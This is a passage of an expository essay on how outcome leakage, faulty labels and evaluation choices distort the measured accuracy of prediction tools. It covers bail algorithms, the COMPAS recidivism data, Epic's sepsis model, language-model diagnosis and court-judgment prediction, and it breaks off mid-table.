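The researchers estimated the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, and checked the results using contraction, which compares lenient and strict judges. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from across the algorithm's risk ranking, rather than being the next-riskiest on it.

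The estimate for jailing depends heavily on the filled-in outcomes. Jailing 153 people instead of 264 means releasing at least 111 whose behaviour on release nobody observed. The evidence is firmer for the defendants the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court. Both figures were observed rather than estimated, but we still don't know how the people in jail would have behaved.

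### If judges disagree with the algorithm

Both gains assume that judges follow the algorithm's ranking in every case. If judges overrode it in a random half of cases, missed appearances would fall from 112 to 98 instead of 84. If they overrode it whenever they disagreed, there would be no improvement. They might also override it wisely, because of something they noticed in the courtroom, and then judges and algorithm together could do better than the simulation. The records don't show which of these would happen, because the judges in them never saw the algorithm's scores.

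Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) discuss an algorithm that the University of Chicago Crime Lab built for New York City with support from the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, a British study using old records of convicted offenders, concludes that its models perform well enough for police to consider using them to prevent reoffending. Accurate forecasts are a reason to run a trial, but they don't show that police would prevent any crimes by using them.

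Judges may also care about things that the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge might jail a man because his wife is afraid of him, and the measure in the table would count that as a mistake if he was certain to come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues looked at other outcomes and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. But they could only check aims that were reflected in the data. A judge who released a risky defendant so that the defendant could keep a job or look after a child would still look careless.

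Later work on the city's judges tries to separate mistakes from differences in values. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The method allows for judges having private information and different views on how bad each type of error is, so different priorities cannot easily explain the result. The estimate does not show whether the remaining judges predict well.

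### A faulty dataset from Florida

Missing outcomes were the main difficulty in New York. The first problem with the best-known dataset on a commercial risk score was a simpler one about which people to include.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept only the 11,757 assessed before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists used names and dates of birth to match each person to public criminal records, which they collected up to 1 April 2016. They counted a defendant as a recidivist if he or she was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. In a random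 sample of 400 cases, they had matched 3.75% to the wrong records.

Barenstein (2019) writes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the data ProPublica published became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Barenstein seems to have been the first to point out a mistake in how the journalists built the two-year file.

The records end on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica kept people scored after that date only if they had a new arrest. For example, it kept a defendant scored on 1 July 2014 and arrested six months later, whose outcome was already known. It removed a defendant scored on the same day who had no new arrest in the 21 months before the records end, but who could still have been arrested in the remaining three months of the two-year period.

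Of the 7,214 people in the file, 3,251 (45.1%) were rearrested within two years. Barenstein found that 998 of the 7,214 had been scored after the cutoff, and that all 998 were among those rearrested. Without them, 2,253 of 6,216 people (36.2%) were rearrested.

A breakdown by date makes the fault obvious. Among people scored in each quarter up to March 2014, between 35% and 38% had a new arrest. The rate was 99% in the next quarter and 100% after that. A model given the scoring date could have predicted those 998 arrests without any other information about the defendants. Yet Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, used the same data to criticise ProPublica's analysis and did not identify the mistake. Two criminal justice academics and a court administrator also missed it in a separate rejoinder.

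One way to correct the file is to drop everyone scored after the cutoff. Another is survival analysis, which counts each person for as long as the records cover them, so someone with 21 arrest-free months contributes 21 months of evidence. Barenstein used this method on a fuller set of 10,331 people and estimated a two-year recidivism rate of 34%, close to the corrected figure. ProPublica had used a related method in another part of its analysis.

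### Which scores the error changed

ProPublica grouped scores of 5 and above as higher risk. Its file differs from the corrected one only in the number of people with a new arrest.

| Group | Scored 1–4 | Scored 5–10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, both files | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| New arrest, ProPublica's file | 1,216 | 2,035 |
| New arrest, corrected file | 841 | 1,412 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest who had a higher-risk score. It is 1,282 out of 3,963, or 32.3%, in both files, because the correction removes nobody from that group.

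The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. It barely changes, from 37.4% to 37.3%. This is partly luck, because the 998 extra people had nearly the same mix of scores as the other recidivists, with 62% rated higher risk compared with 63% of the others. If all 998 had been rated higher risk, the false negative rate in ProPublica's file would have been 25.9% (841 of 3,251).

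Predictive values start from the score and ask about the outcome. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a higher-risk score who went on to have a new arrest. If $\pi$ is the overall rate of new arrests, and FPR and FNR are the two error rates, then

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{(1-\text{FNR})\,\pi}{(1-\text{FNR})\,\pi+\text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The error rates are almost the same in both files, but $\pi$ is 45.1% in ProPublica's file and 36.2% in the other. The lower $\pi$ reduces the positive predictive value given by the formula from 61% to 52%. It raises the negative predictive value, the share of people with a low score who had no new arrest, from 69% to 76%. Anyone who relied on ProPublica's file would therefore have overestimated how likely people with high scores and people with low scores were to be arrested again.

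The AUROC hardly changes either, because it doesn't depend on how common new arrests are. A researcher who looked only at the AUROC would therefore have had no hint that the file was wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, also barely changes, from 65.4% in ProPublica's file to 65.8% in the corrected one. But a rule that predicts no new arrest for anybody would be right 54.9% of the time in ProPublica's file and 63.8% in the corrected one, so COMPAS's lead over it shrinks from about ten percentage points to two. COMPAS still ranks defendants by risk, which the rule cannot do, but accuracy is a poor measure of that ability when one outcome is much more common than the other.

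The gap between black and white defendants' false positive rates, which started a long dispute about how to define fairness, is also the same in both files. Barenstein therefore thinks the mistake may matter little in practice. That seems right for the question ProPublica asked, but not for researchers who used the file to study how likely a new arrest was at each score.

The dataset has other faults that a different cutoff would not fix. ProPublica calculated people's ages as of April 2016, so the file overstates everyone's age at the time of the decision. It is unclear whether the records include arrests in other states, or how they treat people who died. Broward County used COMPAS in release decisions, and Barenstein cites work by Cowgill that found longer detention before trial affects whether people reoffend. Some outcomes in the file may therefore depend partly on the scores being tested.

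### What a rearrest measures

Even a corrected file records arrests, which are only a proxy for offending. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the errors in this proxy are uneven, because police patrol some places more heavily than others and may be quicker to arrest some people. The errors are related to race, so a larger dataset won't average them out.

Bao and colleagues cite evidence from Fogliato and colleagues that the chance of an arrest for a violent offence varies with the offender's characteristics, including race. This counts against treating violent arrests as an unbiased measure, as some researchers have proposed, even though police have less discretion about whether to pursue a robbery than a drug offence. One partial remedy from other fields is to ask people about their own offending and add the answers to the official records.

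Unequal policing also affects the inputs. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests were a sign of real trouble in a white man's record but meant almost nothing in a black man's, because police there arrested black men for trivial things all the time. If heavy policing gives someone more past arrests and also makes a new arrest more likely, past arrests will predict new ones well even where they are a poor guide to crime, and an aid can score well in a replay by learning where policing is heavy.

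Failure to appear, the outcome in the New York study, has a similar problem. American law allows detention to prevent flight, but the records include every missed appearance, and surveys suggest that people often miss court because of work, transport or confusion about the schedule. A parent without childcare gets the same label as someone who has left the state. The label also doesn't reflect the hearings a person did attend. The reason for an absence matters for the decision as well as for the score, because a text message reminder may be enough to get the parent to court.

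The follow-up period can also be wrong for the decision being tested. A judge deciding on bail needs to know what the defendant might do before trial. ProPublica took its two-year period from Northpointe's user guide, which was sensible for checking what the company promised. But as Bao and colleagues point out, two years of follow-up includes arrests made after the case had closed, when the bail decision no longer applied. The same data can therefore test the score fairly without being a good test of its use in setting bail.

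### COMPAS against lay people

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) also used the Broward data, to test whether a risk score predicts better than people without training. They took 1,000 defendants from the 7,214-person file and wrote a short description of each, with the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. They then recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

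Lay participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS, which has 137. This strong result about COMPAS doesn't depend on how the lay participants did their task.

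The lay people's performance is harder to interpret. Individual accuracy varied widely, with the worst participant right only 38% of the time, and the pooled figure measures the combined judgment of a crowd, which no courtroom has available. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS was more accurate than the average participant, by a small but statistically significant margin.

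Holsinger and colleagues also argue that the experiment made the task unusually easy. After every answer, the website told participants whether they were right and their average accuracy so far, so they could learn what predicted a new arrest. Judges almost never get this kind of feedback. The descriptions contained only relevant facts, whereas a real case file is full of details that may distract or mislead. They also suspect that some participants looked up the main risk factors online to earn a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%, but have no evidence of this.

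In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested the objection about feedback. They recruited 645 new participants and gave feedback to about half of them, chosen at random. They used two outcomes from the Broward data, one common and one rare, and told all participants how common the outcome was. The results for participants who received feedback come from their last ten answers, after they had had time to learn.

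| Outcome | How common | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

When people predicted any new arrest, the original result held up, and feedback made little difference. People without feedback did far worse than COMPAS at predicting violent crime, and most of their mistakes were false alarms. They misjudged about 40% of defendants. Missed cases could account for at most 11 percentage points of that, so they must have wrongly predicted a violent arrest for at least 29 of every 100 defendants. Feedback led people to predict fewer arrests, although knowing the rate had not been enough to make them do so.

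COMPAS's 89% accuracy only matches what a person would have scored by answering "no" every time. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods*, a comment on the original experiment, likewise argues that the choice of measure matters, and that simple accuracy can hide important ways in which statistical methods outperform lay people.

The cutoff error also matters here because the 48% rate of new arrests comes from ProPublica's faulty file, and lay people did best when the two outcomes were evenly split. The 1,000 defendants would be expected to include about 138 of the 998 people who should not have been in that file, and removing them would lower the rate to about 40%. Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on a corrected sample, so it is unclear how much the correction would have hurt the lay people's results.

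Lin and colleagues also tested how well people ranked defendants by risk, which doesn't require knowing how common the outcome is. They used records from two other places, with scores from a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw only a few basic facts, while others also saw about ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. With only the basic facts, participants ranked defendants about as well as the statistical tools did. The extra facts improved the researchers' own statistical model but hardly helped the participants.

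In one of these datasets, 9% of people on probation went back to prison or jail. When participants had the fuller descriptions, the half of the group they rated riskier contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' model. A random half would contain 50% on average. The task was still easier than reading a real file, because all ten extra facts were relevant to risk. None of these experiments tested judges, who also hear from lawyers and see the defendant. The decisions of judges in New York are better evidence of how judges compare with an algorithm.

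## Audits of medical records and written-up cases

The algorithm in the New York bail study used only information that the judge already had at the hearing. That limit is harder to set in a hospital, because doctors and nurses keep adding to a patient's record while an aid is scoring it, and much of what they add reflects what they already suspect.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk.

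Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

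Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that Epic criticised these findings. Part of the gap arose because Epic had used billing codes to determine who had sepsis and when it began, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based only on billing codes was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

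### Scores from before the first sign of treatment

The 2021 study counted scores until a patient met the sepsis criteria. But doctors often act before then, and a warning is of little use once they have ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore used an earlier cutoff. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score within three periods.

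| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has no clinical meaning because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as other patients in the hospital.

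The "signs of treatment" were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

The sepsis model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A replay would count this as a successful early warning. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says she suspects that some of the model's inputs encode doctors' suspicions.

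The results for individual orders fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.61 for scores from before doctors ordered any fluids, but 0.53 for scores from before they ordered any blood culture, which they tend to do when they strongly suspect an infection.

These orders may not explain all of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting earlier is also harder when less data is available. The median sepsis patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on file when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The same loss would have brought Epic's model down to 0.53, so more than half of its fall might have happened without the doctors' orders.

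The study is therefore strong evidence that the model gave Michigan's doctors almost no early warning, but weaker evidence that it mostly copied them.

### What Epic changed

An Epic spokesperson said in response to the 2024 study that multiple organisations had studied the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By then Epic had replaced the model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported on documents in which Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders.

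The current model, version 2, came out in 2022 and uses gradient-boosted trees, the same method as the New York bail algorithm. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. They tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to local patients. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same visits.

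They also repeated the test that version 1 had failed, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. The lowest figure, 0.80, came from Michigan, where version 1 had scored 0.47. The two Michigan results come from different years and use different definitions of sepsis, so the difference somewhat exaggerates the improvement. But version 2 also beat version 1 at all four health systems when both were tested on the same patients with the same definition.

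The model ranked patients well, but its alerts were often wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The researchers left out sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. This exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan.

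Doctors' suspicions can still affect the results through the labels. The study's definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. The researchers identified suspected infections from a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an untreated patient could not count as a case. Doctors at all four systems could also see the alerts, so an alert might have prompted the orders that made the model's prediction count as correct. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. However, version 1 had already been producing alerts at the same hospitals, which may have affected the earlier rate too.

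Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from doctors. They ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. In two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and such patients are fairly easy to rank below those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

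Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they counted only scores from before treatment, which is true for blood cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, and in the 2024 Michigan study a lactate test was the first sign of treatment in almost half of the sepsis cases. The fall in AUROC is hard to interpret because average precision (roughly the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, averaged over all thresholds) rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. The restriction may also have changed which patients were compared.

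### One score per stay or one score per hour

A sepsis model produces hundreds of scores during a long hospital stay, but researchers often keep only the highest one. That score shows whether the model would ever have raised an alarm for the patient. A doctor who gets an alert needs to know whether sepsis is likely in the next few hours. To test how well the model predicts that, researchers have to count every score.

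In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of Epic's model using both peak scores and hour-by-hour predictions from the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 with peak scores and 0.62 with hourly predictions, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

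One reason is that the peak method treated the two groups of patients differently. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, so the results excluded any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. But half of those patients stayed for less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

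The gap was much smaller at the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, where the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for whole visits and 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions with a 12-hour horizon. Those hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients, while the Boston hospitals used the standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. This method removes any advantage a model gains from the fact that sepsis usually begins soon after arrival, which probably explains some of the difference.

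Hospitals often mute an aid for a few hours after an alert to avoid annoying staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered a false alert earlier, and the muting that followed silenced the later, useful alert.

### A change of hospital in Berlin

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) lets readers separate the effect of the scoring method from the effect of moving to a new hospital. The researchers trained a neural network on American intensive care records from MIMIC and applied it, without retraining, to BerlinICU, a set of 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

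The researchers first changed the data but kept the scoring method the same. They counted every hourly score and measured how well it predicted sepsis beginning within six hours. The AUROC was 0.84 on the American test data and 0.67 on the Berlin data. This fall of 0.17 is not due to peak scores, but it does include the effect of a change in the label. The Berlin data had no culture results, so the researchers inferred infections from at least three days of antibiotics.

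They then changed the scoring method on the same Berlin data. Peak scores gave an AUROC similar to that of hourly scores. A third method, which takes a single score exactly six hours before onset, gave an AUROC of 0.61. No hospital could use an aid this way, because nobody knows the time of onset six hours beforehand.

Whether the researchers counted every score or only the peak therefore seemed to make no difference in Berlin, but peak scores depend on how long each patient is observed. Suppose a patient who will never develop sepsis has a 1% chance of an unusually high score in any given hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of at least one such score is about 10% over 10 hours and 63% over 100 hours. If patients without sepsis are observed for longer, their peaks rise by chance alone, and the AUROC falls.

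To remove this effect, the researchers paired each patient without sepsis with one who developed it, and cut off the record of the patient without sepsis at the same number of hours after admission as the other patient's sepsis began. The AUROC for peak scores in Berlin rose by 0.08, to about 0.75, while the hourly figure barely changed. The two methods had therefore agreed only because the difference in observation time lowered the peak figure. In Boston the peak method made the model look better, since most patients without sepsis went home within hours. The same bias may have lowered the 0.47 in the 2024 Michigan study, where half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission and patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours.

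Matching also reduces the estimated drop in performance between the American and Berlin data. It lowered the hourly AUROC on the American data by 0.06 because it removed the hours just before discharge, when patients are stable and easy to recognise as low-risk. The drop then shrinks from 0.17 to 0.11, so about a third of the apparent loss came from those easy hours.

The researchers prefer to count every hour without matching, because a real aid keeps running until discharge. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, the model would have raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, compared with 0.25 in the American data. On a ward with ten such patients, the difference would be three more false alarms an hour.

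### Codes and notes written too late

Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 published models and found that 37 used discharge codes, which, unlike antibiotic orders, are not in the record while the patient is still being treated. Their own models, which predicted death from the codes alone, did better than published models that also used the rest of the record.

Apart from brain death and cardiac arrest, the codes that revealed the outcome included palliative care and "do not resuscitate" status. After adjustment for the other codes, the odds of death were about 98 times as high for patients with the palliative care code. A less obvious code was a superficial injury to the cornea, which was the 17th most important input to one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record a scratched eye only when the patient has no more serious problem, which would make the code a sign that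 the patient was stable.

The documentation for MIMIC warns researchers not to use the codes from a hospital stay to predict outcomes in the same stay. Some codes have a flag that marks the condition as present on admission, but this doesn't solve the problem because coders assign the flag after the code. Codes from earlier stays are safer, at least for lasting conditions such as diabetes.

The review counted the models that used the codes but did not measure how much each model's score would fall without them. A model that also has vital signs and test results might score only slightly lower without the codes, but it still could not be used as published. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model in live use has to get its inputs by repeating the steps that produced its training data.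 For a patient still in the hospital, the search for discharge codes would find nothing.

Written notes are harder to check because the revealing information can be in any sentence. *From Sentiment to Signal* lists examples such as mentions of comfort care, limits on treatment, family meetings and bereavement support. A model that reads a note about a meeting to discuss comfort care can predict death very accurately, but it has only detected a decision that the doctors and family have already made. Checking the time of the note is not enough, because the meeting may well come before the prediction.

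The paper recommends that researchers search for such language and also report results that exclude the last 24 and the last 48 hours of each stay. A useful warning would be most likely in the last two days before a death, so these results give a rough limit on how much the model depends on late notes and should not replace the main result.

The problem is especially serious for studies that predict death from the emotional tone of notes, because notes about dying have the strongest tone. Even so, in a study of 27,477 intensive care patients, adding the tone of nursing notes to a standard severity score raised the AUROC only from 0.809 to 0.819. Notes were far more useful in a hospital-wide model for detecting sepsis, where they supplied 73% of the inputs and the AUROC was 0.95. A hospital relying on that AUROC would first want to know how well the model did before anyone had recorded a suspected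 infection, a test that Epic's first version failed.

### Published diagnostic puzzles

Researchers often test language models on cases that doctors have written up for teaching or publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, for example, regularly prints a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis before the journal reveals the answer. These cases are convenient because they are short and the answer is usually certain.

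But whoever writes up such a case already knows the diagnosis. Suppose a man comes to hospital with a fever and aching joints, and tests eventually show that he has brucellosis, an infection that people can catch from unpasteurised milk. The doctor who writes up the case will mention that the man had recently stayed with relatives who keep goats. On the day he arrived, that detail might have been on the ninth page of his notes, or nobody might have asked about it. The write-up will also leave out most of the tests that didn't help with the diagnosis.

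Written-up cases can leak the outcome in a way that a check of dates can't detect. Every fact in the write-up may come from before the diagnosis, but the author chose which facts to include afterwards. The mention of goats in a one-page summary, for example, can give the model a clue to the diagnosis.

Written-up cases can also make a model look less accurate than it would be on an ordinary ward, because journals favor rare diseases and misleading symptoms. A score on published cases is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on everyday patients, and it is not obvious whether it is too high or too low. The case and its answer may also have been in the model's training data.

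### Models that have to ask for the facts

Hager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, used real records to measure how much a model benefits when someone else has gathered the information. The records came from 2,400 patients in MIMIC who had one of four common causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis. In one version of the test, the model received all the relevant findings at once. In the other, it began with the patient's account of the illness and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans itself.

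The best model's accuracy fell from about 68% to about 55% when it had to request the patient information itself. The patients and diagnoses were the same, so the drop came from having to decide what to request. Doctors did better than the models even when the models had all the information. The models also sometimes ignored instructions, and their answers changed with the order of the findings. All the models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because it tests gathering information separately from making a diagnosis, which a finished write-up doesn't allow.

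Later models did much better at asking for information. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 of the *New England Journal* cases into step-by-step exercises. The model saw a short opening and then had to ask questions or order tests, each of which had a price. A second language model, which had the full case, supplied the answers. OpenAI's o3 reached the right diagnosis in about 79% of cases. A Microsoft system that made o3 weigh competing diagnoses and costs got 80%, at about a third of the cost. Practising doctors averaged 20%, but they could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, as they normally would for a case this hard.

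The exercise also dealt with one clue that authors leave behind. If the model asked for a test that the article didn't mention, a reply of "not available" would have revealed that the test was irrelevant, so the second model made up a plausible result. But the case openings still came from articles whose authors knew the answer, and every patient had a disease interesting enough to publish.

### Unedited emergency records

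In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which first appeared in 2024, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on published diagnostic puzzles. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of 143 cases. They then compared an o1 model with two experienced doctors on fewer than 80 randomly chosen patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, using the text of the records as it stood at the time. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which were the model's.

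At triage, when a nurse had recorded only basic information, the model gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, while the two doctors did so in about half. By admission, the model was right in about 80% of cases and the doctors had narrowed the gap.

The figures for puzzles and for emergency patients are not directly comparable because the diseases and grading differed. But the comparison with doctors on unedited records shows that the model's skill did not depend on an author tidying up the case. Newer models are more capable than o1, so its accuracy probably underestimates what AI can now do with such records.

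The model had its largest lead at triage, when the record contained much less of the emergency doctors' work. By admission, the record included their notes and the tests they had chosen, so a correct answer partly reflected their thinking, as with the antibiotic orders in Epic's model. But the two doctors in the comparison also had only the text, while a doctor in the emergency department could have looked at the patient and asked another question.

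## Audits of court texts written after the verdict

Judges choose the outcome of a case and then have to justify it in the judgment. This gives them a stronger reason to pick facts that fit than doctors have when writing up a puzzling case, because doctors know the diagnosis but did not choose it. Most research on forecasting court decisions, a field called legal judgment prediction, still uses judgments as the input because many courts publish them and few publish the papers that each side filed beforehand.

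### Facts that the judge has already decided

Suppose a baker claims unfair dismissal and writes in the claim form that nobody had ever complained about lateness. The employer replies that a manager gave two warnings. At the hearing, the judge believes the manager, so the judgment lists the two warnings among the facts of the case. Anyone who reads that list knows how the judge resolved the main dispute, which neither side's lawyer could have known before the hearing.

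*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that judges usually settle the facts only when they reach judgment, so a realistic forecast has to start from the evidence. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, note that courts describe only the facts that bear on the legal rules they consider relevant. If the baker also complained about unpaid overtime but the judge thought this irrelevant to the dismissal, the judgment may not mention it.

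Soh (2024), in *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference*, expresses the problem as a formula. The text of a decision, $D$, depends on the outcome $Y$, the legal factors $X$, other influences $W$ such as political ideology, and the judge's writing style $J$. If $t$ is the process of writing the decision, a model $g$ that estimates the outcome from the text is

$$\hat Y = g(D) = g\big(t(Y, X, W, J)\big).$$

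The outcome is one of the inputs, so the model partly estimates $Y$ from $Y$. The usual remedy is to delete whatever states the outcome. Soh did this for 22,653 rulings on internet domain names, removing the sections with the panel's reasoning and decision, along with words such as "transfer" and "deny". But Soh warns that the remaining sections may still present the facts in a way that favours the outcome.

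How much this matters depends on the task. Papers in this field use the word "prediction" for three different ones:

| Task | What the program reads | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the stated verdict | The whole judgment | Sorting an archive by outcome |
| Classifying a decided case | The judgment without its verdict | Studying which facts go with which results |
| Forecasting | Documents from before the decision | Advising someone on whether to sue or settle |

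The confusion comes partly from the word "predict". In machine learning, predicting a label means guessing one the program hasn't seen, even if the event happened years ago. A lawyer who wants to know how an old case ended can read the judgment.

### A survey of 171 papers

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used information from before the decision. Another three might have done so, but the reviewers could not tell because the data was private.

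Those 12 papers reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. Many of the others reported more than 90%, including 99% for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. The papers cover different courts, and some outcomes are easier to guess than others, so the difference between the two groups doesn't measure the effect of leakage. But it suggests that the field's highest scores are weak evidence of forecasting ability.

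Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, describe the problem as the model essentially having access to the answers. That is a fair description of papers that used the court's reasoning as an input, but most systems used only the court's statement of facts, where the leak is subtler and harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues also explain why real forecasting is difficult even with good data: the available documents may omit some context, judges interpret arguments differently, and the law changes over time. Each jurisdiction also has its own rules, which limits how many past cases are useful for training.

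### The same human rights cases before and after judgment

The European Court of Human Rights allows a cleaner comparison. The court receives applications from people who say a state has violated their rights. For roughly 15–20% of them, it sends the government a summary of the complaint with questions to answer, often years before it rules. Researchers can then compare this summary with the judgment's description of the same case.

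In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained models on older cases and tested them on cases the court decided in a later year. The models predicted whether the court found any violation.

The researchers scored them with Macro-F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy for each possible answer. Precision is the share of the model's "violation" answers that were right, and recall is the share of actual violations that it found. For each answer,

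$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and Macro-F1 is the plain average of these values over all the answers. For example, when one neural network read the earlier documents for cases decided in 2019, its precision for "violation" was 0.72 and its recall was 0.63, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Its F1 for "no violation" was 0.61, so its Macro-F1 was 0.64. A program that always answered "violation" would have been right in 58% of those cases, but its Macro-F1 would have been only 0.37, because its F1 for "no violation" would be zero.

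The table shows the Macro-F1 of that neural network and of a simpler model that looks for telltale words and short phrases.

| Year of decision | Simple model, judgment | Simple model, earlier document | Neural network, judgment | Neural network, earlier document |
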